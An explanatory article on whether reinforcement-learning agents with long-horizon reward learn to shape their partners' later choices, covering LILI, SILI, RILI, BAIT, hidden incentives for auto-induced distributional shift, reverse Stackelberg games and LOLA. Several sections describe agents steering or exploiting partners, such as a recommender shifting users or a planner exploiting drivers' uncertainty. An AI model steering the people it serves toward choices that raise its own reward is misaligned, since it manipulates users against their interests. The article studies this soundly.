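# Whether learning agents shape the later choices of their human partners

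## What shaping a partner means, and why long-run reward can produce it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards more often. This training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. The simplest theory of the method assumes that the agent's surroundings follow the same laws throughout, as a maze does. This assumption fails when the surroundings include people. Someone who has dealt with a delivery robot or a chat assistant ten times will deal with it differently the eleventh time, partly because of what the machine did the first ten times.

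An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can increase its reward in two ways. (The partner may be a person or another program, and its aims may agree or conflict with the agent's.) The agent can respond better to the partner's current behaviour, or it can act now in a way that makes later meetings with the partner more rewarding. Roboticists, game theorists and AI safety researchers have all studied the second, mostly using programs in place of people because programs can be run through any number of meetings. Whether the results carry over to people is an open question that depends on three separate claims: that a machine may change what people later choose, that it may gain from the change, and that training may have produced the behaviour because of that gain. The third claim does not follow from the other two, which is much of the reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

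### Reacting, predicting and shaping

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) starts with a driving example. An autonomous car earns reward for slowing the human-driven cars near it when there is heavy traffic or a construction zone ahead. It meets the same driver every day because they have similar commutes. On the first day the car brakes, and the driver behind it brakes too. But the driver saw no reason for the braking, and the next day goes around the car without hesitation. The car's policy no longer works, even though the road hasn't changed.

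Each of these meetings is one interaction. The driver's strategy is their overall way of acting in an interaction, either following the car or avoiding it. The car can't observe the strategy directly, so it has to infer it from the speed and steering its sensors detect. A partner whose strategy changes over time is non-stationary, and the rule for how it changes from one interaction to the next is the partner's strategy dynamics.

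Reacting means choosing the action that suits the driver's current strategy. If the driver will pass as soon as the car slows sharply, the car should slow gradually to keep the driver behind it for as long as it can. If the driver will slow down too, the car can brake at once. Predicting means using the last interaction to anticipate which strategy the driver will follow, before the driver shows it. Shaping means acting now to influence the strategy the driver will follow later. For example, the car brakes gently for a week, even where rough braking would earn it more reward, so that the driver behind it trusts it and slows down on the day of the roadworks.

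Much of the older research covers only how agents react to and predict each other's behaviour. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) lists five ways in which learning algorithms deal with non-stationary behaviour. Some ignore it, and most of these lose their theoretical guarantees. Some forget what they learned earlier and learn afresh. Some prepare for one class of opponent, such as the worst possible one. Some learn a model of the opponent, which they can reuse if the opponent returns to an old strategy. Others also model the opponent's own reasoning about the learner, an approach called theory of mind. An agent could do any of these very well and still have no reason to prefer one future partner to another. It has a reason only if it receives reward from later interactions and that reward counts in its training.

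The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. Training multiplies a reward by this factor once for every interaction the agent has to wait for it. At 0.9, a reward at the next interaction counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now, and a reward ten interactions away counts for about a third. At 0, only the present interaction counts, and the training is called myopic. Training on the sum of rewards over many interactions is called long-horizon. A myopic car can react to a driver and predict the driver's actions, even perfectly, but its training doesn't reward it for improving how the driver behaves in later interactions.

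### Three conditions

Broadly, influence is any change in a partner's choices that the agent causes. Most influence in this sense is of no interest, such as the effect of a stalled car on the drivers behind it. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) offer a narrower definition. They call a new robot policy influential if its expected cumulative reward is higher than that of the robot's initial policy, and if the person facing it follows a policy different from their baseline. Other researchers had measured influence by, for instance, removing the robot and checking whether the person behaved differently. Sagheb and colleagues object that not every deviation from normal behaviour is meaningful, so they also require a gain in reward.

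An agent shapes its partner when it influences the partner's later choices and learned to do so because that influence raises its own reward. To count as shaping, the behaviour must also be absent when the same learner is trained myopically.

The requirement that the partner change rules out cases where the agent only predicts better. For example, a car might learn to recognise avoiders and brake only for followers. It would earn more reward than before, but drivers would behave as they always had. The requirement that the agent gain rules out accidental changes. A car that brakes for no visible reason turns followers into avoiders, which is a real and lasting change in behaviour, but the car is worse off for it.

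The myopic control deals with cases where an agent changes its partner and benefits, but the change played no part in the agent's learning. Suppose gentle braking also earns more reward on the same day, perhaps because the reward counts brake wear. A car trained only on same-day reward will learn to brake gently, drivers will come to trust it, and their trust will increase its reward. The car would have learned the same policy if drivers were incapable of trust. The effect may still matter a good deal to the people who encounter the car, but a designer who wanted to remove it would have to look for the cause in the daily reward, because shortening the horizon would do nothing.

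The control also avoids the need to test for intentions. Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as "intentional change", but intentions are hard to check for in a neural network. Researchers can instead train the same learner twice, as Xie and colleagues did when they ran their full method, LILI, alongside a version that makes greedy decisions for the current interaction only.

In the notation of Sagheb and colleagues, a person's policy is a function of the whole history of interaction. In that sense, a driver who follows gentle cars and avoids rough ones has a single policy throughout, and no robot changes it. It is therefore sensible to compare the strategies the partner actually uses with each agent after the same number of meetings. The gain must also be over the whole series, since an agent that shapes its partner may well do worse at the start.

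Myopic training is also harder to arrange than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive present when a behaviour would raise performance, revealed when a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued when the learner actually does it. With a discount factor of 0, the incentive to change one's partner should be present but not revealed. They tested this in a tiny version of the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each side does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous move, so defecting raises its reward now, while cooperating raises its reward on the next move. A basic learning algorithm with the discount factor at 0 almost never cooperated. The researchers then ran many such learners in parallel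 and had an outer procedure periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The researchers attribute this partly to the outer procedure's longer time horizon, which leads it to select for payoffs that no single learner has reason to seek.

A stranger result came from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward for each action. With a discount factor of 0 and no outer procedure, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Such a learner mostly repeats its last action, so its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from rounds that follow its own cooperation, and those rounds have high rewards. The estimate therefore reflected a correlation between the learner's habits and its circumstances.

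So a control agent trained to be myopic may still be selected for long-run reward. This happens if an experimenter trains twenty myopic agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward over a hundred meetings. If that agent then behaves like its long-horizon counterpart, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that neither shapes its partner. Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy that could serve as a second control. They rotated the agents among the partners, so that an agent that influenced a partner's choices did not stay to benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary rate in most settings of their small games, but it did not work in their simulation of a news recommender.

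### The model with a hidden strategy

Xie and colleagues put the driving example into a formal model. Number the interactions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write z(i) for the partner's strategy in interaction i. Within that interaction z(i) stays constant. It affects how the world moves, because the chance of reaching a next state s′ from the present state s after the agent's action a is T(s′ | s, a, z(i)); if the driver behind is an avoider, other cars may begin to pass as well. It also affects the reward, R(s, z(i)), since the same position on the road is worth less when the driver behind will not stay there. After a set number of time steps the interaction ends, and the agent has a record of it, τ(i), made up of the states, actions and rewards it went through. Then the strategy changes:

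z(i+1) ~ f( · | z(i), τ(i))

The partner's next strategy is drawn from a probability distribution f, which depends on the partner's current strategy z and on the agent's experience in the interaction that just ended. The agent observes neither z nor f.

Everything turns on τ(i) being in there. The agent's own actions are part of τ(i). Through them it has some hold on z(i+1), and z(i+1) affects what the agent can earn next time. Write V(i) for the total reward in interaction i. A myopic agent maximises the expected value of V(1), then of V(2), then of V(3), each by itself, and takes the partner's strategy as given, like the weather. A long-horizon agent maximises the expected value of

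V(1) + γV(2) + γ²V(3) + …

where γ is the discount factor. Now a loss in V(1) can be worth accepting if it moves the later strategies far enough. No designer has to add a bonus for influencing people. Some earlier methods did add one, and Xie and colleagues point out that in their own approach influence arises without it.

The γ in this sum applies once per interaction. Many programs instead discount per time step, where a factor of 0.99 compounds to about 0.61 over an interaction of 50 steps and about 0.37 over one of 100. An agent with a high per-step factor may therefore give fairly little weight to reward from later interactions.

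The model assumes that f never changes. Sagheb and colleagues add another hidden variable, φ, for the person's way of responding. In their version, z changes quickly in response to the latest events, while φ changes slowly as the person reconsiders how to respond to such events. For example, a driver who yields to a merging car the first few times may later accelerate to shut it out. The model of Xie and colleagues is the special case in which φ is constant, so an agent that uses it loses influence as people adapt.

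Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, make φ concrete as a number from 0 to 1 that represents how defensive the person believes the robot to be. In their model of lane merging, drivers put progress ahead of safety when this belief is near 1 and yield when it is near 0. An accommodating car therefore loses out in this model, whereas an abrupt car loses out in the example of Xie and colleagues. Whether patience or assertiveness works better depends on the partner's dynamics, and the agent has to learn which to use.

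### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take an invented partner with two strategies, following and avoiding, and an agent with two actions, pushing and holding back.

| | Agent pushes | Agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Partner follows | earns 3; partner becomes an avoider | earns 2; partner stays a follower |
| Partner avoids | earns 1; partner stays an avoider | earns 0; partner becomes a follower |

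The numbers come from the small game in Krueger and colleagues, with 1 added to each and the result doubled. Here, a partner replaces the agent's former self.

Pushing earns the agent 1 more than holding back in each row, so a myopic agent will push whatever the partner is doing. In each column, the agent earns 2 more with a follower than with an avoider. The partner's next strategy depends only on what the agent does now, so a push gains 1 immediately and loses 2 at the next interaction, which discounting reduces to 2γ. Holding back is better when 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2. At exactly 1/2 every policy is worth the same, and below 1/2 the agent should always push, even if it understands its partner perfectly.

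Suppose γ is 0.9 and the partner starts as a follower. An agent that always holds back earns 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which is 2/(1 − γ), or 20. One that always pushes earns 3 once and 1 ever after, which comes to 3 + γ/(1 − γ), or 12. One that alternates between pushing the follower and winning it back earns 3 at every other interaction and nothing in between, which comes to 3/(1 − γ²), or about 15.8. Exploiting the partner and then repairing the damage therefore earns more than always pushing, but much less than always holding back. If the partner starts as an avoider, the agent has to give up 1 at the outset to win it over, but holding back throughout still earns 18, compared with 10 for pushing throughout.

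The agent with γ at 0.9, which holds back, meets the three conditions. Its partner follows, whereas the partner of its myopic twin avoids from the second meeting on. It earns 20, while the twin earns 12. The twin, which is the same learner with γ at 0, pushes. The twin is ahead by 3 to 2 after one meeting and by 3.9 to 3.8 after two, and the agent that holds back takes the lead only with the third, by 5.42 to 4.71. An experiment with two meetings would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order. If the last meeting is known in advance, a long-horizon agent should hold back until then and push at the end, because there is no later reward to lose.

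Neither the table nor the three conditions cover what the partner gets out of being shaped. The follower may have been tricked or may be glad of a smoother drive. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works well, its warnings change what drivers do and so make its own predictions false, which is what people want from such a system.

### Nash, Stackelberg and reverse Stackelberg outcomes

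Two adapting parties can settle into different equilibria, depending on whether either takes account of how the other will respond. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, define these equilibria for games between a person and a machine. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own action. This is the natural outcome to expect when both act at the same time and neither considers how the other will respond. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, chooses its action knowing that the other, the follower, will give its best response. Either the person or the machine can be the leader.

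In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule that sets its response to each choice the follower could make, instead of committing to a single action. The follower then chooses, and that choice determines the leader's action. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, name road tolls and electricity prices as problems of this kind. In their example, the leader picks a number L and the follower a number F, and each wants to minimize its own cost. The leader's cost is (F − 5)² + L², so it would like F to be 5 and L to be 0. The follower's cost is L² + F² − LF, and its best response to any fixed L is half of L, so if the leader simply plays 0, the follower also plays 0. If the leader instead announces the rule L = 2F − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3F² − 30F + 100. That is lowest at F = 5, where the rule makes L equal to 0, so the leader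 gets its preferred outcome.

The same two cost functions also give the Nash outcome and the ordinary Stackelberg outcome, in which the leader moves to 2 because it expects the follower to respond with L/2.

| Outcome | L | F | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Stackelberg | 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The follower gives its best response every time in this table, yet it ends up paying 25 where it had been paying nothing. Responding rationally does not protect a player if the other side sets the terms. In other games, a leader's rule can leave both sides better off.

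In these definitions, the leader announces its action or its rule, but in repeated play it may not have to. A partner who meets an agent often enough can learn from experience how the agent responds to each move, and long-horizon training can settle on whichever rule serves the agent best. The driver, for example, learns that the car drives smoothly around people who stay behind it. The definitions appeal to experimenters, who can compute the outcomes beforehand and see which of them a person and a machine reach. Reaching the machine's preferred outcome does not prove shaping, because a programmer can write the rule by hand. The partner's behaviour would still change and the machine would still gain, even though the machine had not learned the rule.

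### When long-run reward does not produce shaping

The partner may ignore the agent, in which case f does not depend on τ(i) in the model. The partner's strategy may still change in a pattern that the agent can learn to predict, but the agent cannot shape it. In one simulation by Xie and colleagues, for example, a spacecraft has to find a landing pad that switches sides after every round, whatever the craft did. If the partner in the example with the follower and the avoider ignored the agent, a push would not reduce later reward, so the agent should push at any discount factor. Sagheb and colleagues accordingly confine influence to interdependent settings, where the robot's performance depends on what the person does and the person is willing to change in response to the robot.

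An agent also has no incentive to shape a partner if the partner's response doesn't affect the agent's reward. If a follower were worth no more than an avoider, restraint would reduce the agent's reward by 1 today and bring no later gain. Even if a follower were worth 1 more, the later gain would not make up for that loss at any discount factor below 1. Xie and colleagues tested several simulated tasks in which all of the partner's strategies served the agent equally well, and the long-horizon learner performed the same as its greedy version. This isn't evidence that the learner can't shape a partner, because doing so would not have increased its reward in those tasks.

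In the remaining case, which is the hardest to recognise from outside, the agent could gain reward by changing its partner's later choices, but doing so is too difficult to learn. Krueger and colleagues give limited capacity, too little data, stronger competing incentives and chance as reasons why a learner may not pursue an incentive that its training reveals. This happens in the invented example if an avoider comes back only after the agent has held back five times running. At a discount factor of 0.9, holding back still brings more reward than pushing throughout, about 11.8 against 10. But an agent that starts by choosing at random will hold back five times in a row in only one attempt out of 32, and from the other 31 it learns that holding back brings no reward. In the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated, the outer procedure increased the shift in users only among learners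 whose accuracy was already above 60 per cent; weaker ones caused less shift than learners without it. A small learner that leaves its partner alone is therefore a poor guide to what a more capable one would do with the same reward.

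## Experiments with artificial partners whose strategies must be inferred

In the model with a hidden strategy, the agent observes neither its partner's strategy nor the rule by which that strategy changes. It has to infer both from its own states, actions and rewards before it can shape the partner. Xie and colleagues proposed a method for this, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), and two later algorithms, SILI and RILI, are variations on it. Researchers developed all three on artificial partners, most of which follow a rule that can be stated in a line or two. With partners this simple, researchers can say exactly how the agent influenced them.

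### How LILI learns

LILI trains an encoder, a decoder and a policy at the same time. The encoder is a neural network that takes the record of the last interaction, τ(i−1), and outputs a short list of numbers (eight in these experiments) that predicts z(i), the strategy the partner is about to use. The partner's next strategy also depends on its previous one, but Xie and colleagues leave the previous strategy out because the record usually reveals it. For example, if the driver went around the car last time, the driver was avoiding it.

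The true strategy never appears in the data, so the encoder has no correct answers to learn from. The decoder, a second network, gets around this. It takes the encoder's prediction together with a state and an action from the next interaction, and predicts the state and reward that came next. The same action in the same place has different results against different strategies, so the decoder can only do well if the encoder's numbers carry information about the partner. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

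Σᵢ Σₜ log p( sₜ₊₁(i), rₜ(i) | sₜ(i), aₜ(i), τ(i−1) )

Here t indexes the time steps within an interaction, and i indexes the interactions from the second onwards. The sum is larger when the networks assign higher probabilities to the states and rewards that the agent then experienced.

The policy chooses an action based on the current state and the predicted strategy. It learns by soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from them. The policy's objective is to maximise

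Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, z(i)) ]

This is the earlier discounted sum over interactions, with each interaction's reward written out step by step. Neither formula contains a term for influence, so any influence has to come from the long-run reward.

The myopic version has the same encoder and decoder, but its policy maximises reward in the current interaction only. Comparing the two versions mostly isolates the effect of the horizon, though not completely, because the encoder also learns from the critic's errors and the critic estimates a different quantity in each version.

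### A target that the agent can trap

The clearest result comes from a pursuit game. The agent is a point on a plane, and it has 50 time steps to reach a target on a circle. It can't see the target, but it loses more reward the farther away the target is. It always starts from the same off-centre point, so some parts of the circle are nearer than others. After each interaction, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) around the circle, clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it finished outside.

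An earlier algorithm called LILAC, which assumes that partners change regardless of what the agent does, ended up moving to the centre of the circle, a safe choice for an agent that doesn't know where the target is. The myopic version of LILI predicted the target's position accurately and went straight to it. The full version could have done the same, but it learned to stop slightly short of the target or slightly past it. By choosing which side to stop on, it kept the target moving back and forth near its own starting point.

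The myopic version gains nothing by doing this. The target lies on the circle, so the best place to finish is exactly on the line, and a small miss reduces the reward by about the same amount on either side. The side matters only for the next interaction, which the myopic objective leaves out. If the agent always finished on the same side, the target would go around the circle in about 31 interactions and spend much of that time on the far side. The full version gives up a little reward now to avoid the longer journeys to the far side.

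This behaviour meets all three conditions for shaping. The target spends its time in different places, the agent earns more reward, and the same learner doesn't behave this way when trained myopically. LILI's average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an "oracle" agent that could see the target and about −5.05 for soft actor-critic without a model of the partner.

Xie and colleagues also made the target harder to predict. When they added random variation as large as the average step, LILI's reward fell only to about −1.7. It fell further when they gave the target a longer memory, so that it chose its direction according to where the agent had finished in most of the last N interactions. The encoder received the records of all N.

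| Interactions the target remembers | LILI's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.74 |
| 7 | −3.23 |
| 9 | −3.05 |
| 11 | −4.49 |

Plain soft actor-critic earned about −5.16 in these tests. When the target has a memory of 11, the agent has to finish on the same side at least six times before it can be sure of the target's direction, so a single choice has little visible effect. The agent probably lost the ability to predict the target, not just to steer it, since simply following the target should earn much more than −4.49. Xie and colleagues expect people to have short memories because human reasoning is limited, an assumption the simulations do not test.

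### Tasks in which the horizon made no difference

LILI and its myopic version performed equally well in the other three simulated tasks. In the spacecraft task, the agent can't influence the landing pad. In the two driving tasks, the agent has to pass another car, which moves into the lane the agent chose last time. The agent could therefore control where the car will be next time, but doing so wouldn't improve its score. Its only penalty is 1 point for a collision, and it can avoid every collision by predicting the car's lane.

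These tasks therefore test prediction. In the simpler driving game, soft actor-critic did little better than picking a lane at random, which works about half the time, while myopic LILI learned nearly as fast as the oracle. Myopic LILI had more trouble in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator. It learned that the other car alternated between lanes, but after an occasional collision it mistimed the alternation and failed several times in a row.

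### Air hockey between two robot arms

The second test of shaping used two real robot arms. The striker shot a puck to the left, middle or right, and the agent tried to block it. The agent could observe its own position and how far the puck had come, but not where the striker was aiming. It received a reward of 1 for a block and another 1 if the block was on the left, minus a penalty for its sideways distance from the puck. The striker followed a fixed rule of aiming away from where the agent had finished last time and never shooting in the same direction twice in a row.

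An agent that moved at random blocked 18 per cent of shots. Soft actor-critic learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91 per cent. LILI also drew 41 per cent of the last 200 shots to the left, where blocks were worth more, whereas the myopic version faced an even spread. LILI's average reward per interaction was 1.15 ± 0.05, compared with 1.0 ± 0.05 for the myopic version.

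The striker never shoots in the same direction twice in a row, so it can shoot left at most half the time, and the 41 per cent that LILI drew is close to that limit. A blocker can keep the striker alternating between left and middle by stopping every puck slightly off-centre, always on the same side. If the striker has just shot left and the puck arrives to the left of the blocker's centre, the next shot goes to the middle. If that shot also arrives to the left of centre, the one after goes left again. LILI did learn to block with the edges of its paddle, but this was too brittle for play against people, whose shots are less precise.

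The extra shots to the left explain only part of LILI's higher reward. LILI drew about 8 more shots per 100 to the left than an even spread would give. Each of these adds at most 1 to the reward, so together they raise the average by at most 0.08, about half of the measured gain of 0.15. The rest could come from better blocking or, given the margins of error, from chance.

The agent influenced its partner in the pursuit game by choosing which side of the circle to finish on, and in air hockey by choosing which part of the paddle to use. These choices hardly mattered in the current interaction, so neither experiment required a large sacrifice like that of the car that brakes gently for a week to win a driver's trust. LILI's objective would favour such a sacrifice if the later reward were large enough, but these results don't show that LILI could learn to make one.

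### SILI and the reward for a stable partner

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, argue that learning how a partner's strategy changes, and the best response to every strategy, may take too much data. An agent could instead get the partner to settle on one strategy and then learn to respond to that. Their algorithm, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward:

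R_total = (1 − β) R_task + β R_stable

R_stable is the negative of the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies. In most of the experiments the encoder sorts strategies into separate categories, so the agent loses 1 only when the category changes. The weight β sets how much stability counts, and Wang and colleagues used 0.5. In one pursuit game, values between 0.4 and 0.8 worked well. The agent did not learn to stabilise its partner at lower values and neglected the task at higher ones.

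SILI earned about as much task reward as the oracle, or more, in all seven simulated tasks. The most informative task is a communication game in which the agent has to reach one of three goals. A speaker tells it which one, but in a code that may change. The code stays the same if the agent takes a detour to pass near the speaker. SILI learned to take the detour after about 250 interactions, and then learned the code. LILI began to stabilise the code after about 1,250 interactions, but its task reward fell and it stopped. The detour lowers reward immediately and is worthwhile only once the agent understands the code. Krueger and colleagues' distinction fits this case, because long-horizon reward favours the detour but the learner doesn't pursue it. SILI's bonus rewards the agent for taking the detour before it understands the code.

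Because that bonus rewards SILI for influencing its partner, SILI's success isn't evidence that ordinary task reward leads to influence. The agent's horizon still matters. In tasks where the partner changes strategy only between interactions, the bonus for good behaviour arrives in the next interaction, so a myopic agent would have no reason to earn it. Wang and colleagues did not compare SILI with a myopic version.

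The stability is meant to help the agent's learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues argue that it shouldn't reduce the agent's task reward in the long run, as long as the agent can hold the partner to a strategy that is worth at least as much to the agent as any other. They give no corresponding condition for the partner, and the simulated partners have no rewards of their own. Their opening example is a volleyball player who steps back so that an indecisive teammate knows to go for the ball, which benefits both players because both want to win. But if the target in the pursuit game represented someone who didn't want to be caught, that person would lose by standing still. The bonus could cause problems even when people and robots have the same aims, because a person may need to try several approaches before finding one that is better for both, and SILI's reward penalizes each change.

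### RILI and partners who follow different rules

LILI and SILI both rely on every partner responding in the same way. If one partner moves towards the agent's last position and another moves away from it, the same record should lead to opposite predictions. In *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) gave the encoder the last four interactions instead of one so that it could distinguish between kinds of partner. Trained with three partners who swapped at random, RILI performed better on average than LILI and SILI in a pursuit game, a driving game and a task with a simulated robot arm.

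Parekh and colleagues also wanted the agent to adapt quickly to new partners, so their method freezes the policy and retrains only the encoder and decoder. The agent then samples movements from earlier interactions, predicts the reward each would bring in the coming interaction, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Over 500 interactions, this method adapted faster than training from scratch or continuing to train every component. However, it chooses movements myopically, without accounting for their effect on the new partner's later strategy, even though the same movements may have influenced earlier partners.

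Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, give the partner's rule a hidden variable of its own, p. The strategy dynamics become

z(i+1) = f_p( z(i), τ(i) )

so that two partners with the same strategy and the same experience can still do different things next. One encoder estimates z from the record of an interaction. A second looks at the last four estimates of z and infers p from the pattern. A predictor combines z, p and the latest record into a forecast of the next strategy, with a measure of uncertainty. The policy receives the forecast, p and the uncertainty. It can therefore hedge when the partner is hard to read, for example by reaching for the block the partner has chosen most often. As in LILI, a decoder provides the training signal, though here it reconstructs only the rewards.

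Parekh and Losey tested RILI in similar simulations, with four or five rules per task. Some partners responded to the agent and others ignored it. The rule had a 1 per cent chance of changing after each interaction, so it lasted about 100 interactions on average. RILI's reward approached that of the oracle in every task, while the rewards of LILI and SILI stayed closer to that of soft actor-critic. In the pursuit game, RILI trapped the responsive target near its starting point by finishing alternately inside and outside the circle, as LILI had done with a single partner. LILI, now trained with several kinds of partner, finished inside every time and no longer trapped the target.

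There was no myopic version of RILI, so its higher reward could come from better prediction, from shaping or from both. In one of the main tests it can only have come from prediction. This was a pursuit game in which each new partner moved by a fixed step of up to half a turn in either direction, whatever the agent did. RILI met about 300 such partners in 30,000 interactions and came close to the oracle's reward. It also did well when Parekh and Losey stopped its training and brought back the first five partners. That is good evidence that RILI can recognise many different partners, but these partners could not be influenced. (Parekh and Losey also tested RILI on rules suggested by survey respondents, and with people.)

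### A bound on performance with new partners

Parekh and Losey derive a limit on how badly RILI should do with partners it has never met. They scale the cost of an interaction to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent has trained with N partners drawn at random from some population, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

C_new ≤ C_seen + √( (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N )

C_seen is the average cost with the N partners and C_new is the average across the whole population. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's estimates of z and p have moved from the standard bell curve it started with. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives similar bounds for programs that learn to label data.

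The margin is wide when N is small. If δ is 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, and KL is 0, the most favourable case, the square root is about 0.49 for 10 partners, 0.26 for 40 and 0.06 for 1,000. An agent that incurred no cost with 10 partners could still average nearly half the maximum cost with new ones.

Parekh and Losey tested the bound by training RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 partners and trying each trained agent on 1,000 new ones. The measured cost was below the bound each time, and both fell as the number of training partners rose. They used the game with fixed steps, so the test covers only partners who ignore the agent.

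The derivation is also open to doubt. In the standard theory, the KL term covers everything the program learned from the sample. Here it covers only the estimates of z and p, although the encoders and the policy also learned from the same N partners. The formula may therefore understate the risk that the agent has learned the peculiarities of those partners. Even a sound bound would apply only to new partners from the same population, so a manufacturer that trains a robot on simulated partners would have no guarantee about how it will perform with customers.

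### What changed in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods rely more on planning with an explicit model of the person and less on a policy that discovers influence by trial and error. Sagheb and colleagues formulate the problem as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which the agent can see part of the situation, such as the positions of the cars, but has to infer the rest. They treat LILI and RILI as simplified cases of this framework. The robot keeps a range of possible models of the person and updates them as it learns more. In simulations of pursuit, driving and handling objects, it influenced simulated people more consistently than earlier methods did. An exact solution is practical only for small problems, so larger ones need approximations.

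*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust*, by Mun and colleagues, replaces the learned policy with a planner that is fast enough for a real car. The planner tracks a thousand guesses about the driver's strategy, grouped under 20 guesses about how defensive the driver thinks the robot is. At each step it chooses among 100 possible action sequences in about 0.11 seconds. It looks only five steps ahead in a 75-step encounter, so it can't work out that an action now will bring more reward in a later encounter. Instead, the designers add a term to its objective that rewards keeping the driver unsure whether the robot will yield. A competing term, meant to preserve trust, rewards predictable behaviour. Because the designers chose this influence in advance, it isn't shaping, even if it changes what drivers do later and the planner gains from it.

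*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also uses planning, but to make a person's goals easier to infer. The robot picks actions that lead the person into situations where their behaviour will reveal those goals, whereas LILI infers a strategy from whatever its partner happens to do.

The choice of simulated partner matters more when the planner includes a model of the person. In simulations of 20 successive lane merges, Mun and colleagues found that drivers gave way much more to an unpredictable robot. The simulated driver's total progress was about 1,534 against the version that maximised influence and 1,958 against the version that maximised trust. Against a third version, which was predictable but assertive, it was about 1,963. The researchers conclude that the robot must be unpredictable to have influence, and that seeming assertive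 is not enough. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure about the robot and aggressive after a few steps of certainty. They based this rule on earlier findings about people, and the simulation shows that their planner can exploit it.

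## Experiments in which one learning program shapes another

The partners in the pursuit game and the air hockey match followed rules that researchers had written. A partner can also be a second learning program that adjusts its policy after every game to raise its own reward. In the model with a hidden strategy, z(i) is then the partner's current policy and f is its learning algorithm. "Opponent shaping" is the usual name for methods in which an agent accounts for how its actions will change another learner's updates, though the two sides may have interests in common.

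### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, repeated for many rounds. In each round both players choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect, and then both see the result. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 for each | agent −3, partner 0 |
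| Agent defects | agent 0, partner −3 | −2 for each |

With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting is therefore better for a player in any single round, but two defectors each score 1 less than two cooperators. When the game is repeated, two players who always defect average −2 per round, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, also can't gain by changing alone, but they average −1.

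The strategy of a player who remembers only the last round consists of five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible results. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and, after each game, shifts its five numbers in the direction that would have raised its own reward. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs, which means both players defected almost every time. A naive learner takes later rounds of the same game into account but ignores what the other player will learn from that game, so it can serve as the myopic control for the shapers in this section.

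### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), adds what the naive learner leaves out. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that fix the agent's and the partner's policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards. If the partner is a naive learner with step size η, its next update will be

Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The agent now maximises its reward against the partner as it will be after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small update this is approximately

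V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which the agent should change. The agent's policy affects both factors of the product, but Foerster and colleagues keep only its effect on Δθ₂, the partner's learning. With step size δ, the agent's update is

δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The left term is the naive learner's update. The other term multiplies how much the agent would gain from each change in the partner by how much the agent can affect that change. This second term comes from the derivative of the agent's own reward, so it isn't a bonus of the kind SILI receives.

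An invented case with one number per player shows the effect. The partner cooperates with probability y. The agent cooperates with probability x after the partner has cooperated, and never after a defection. Ignoring discounting, the average rewards per round are

V₁ = −2 + 2y − xy and V₂ = −2 + 2xy − y

The partner's reward changes with y at the rate 2x − 1, so it learns to cooperate if x is above 1/2 and to defect if x is below. If x and y are both 1/2, returning cooperation lowers the agent's reward, and its naive update is −y, or −0.5. This update lowers x, so the partner begins learning to defect. LOLA adds the term 2η(2 − x), which is +1.5 at a step size η of 0.5 and outweighs the −0.5. The agent therefore returns cooperation more often, and the partner learns to cooperate.

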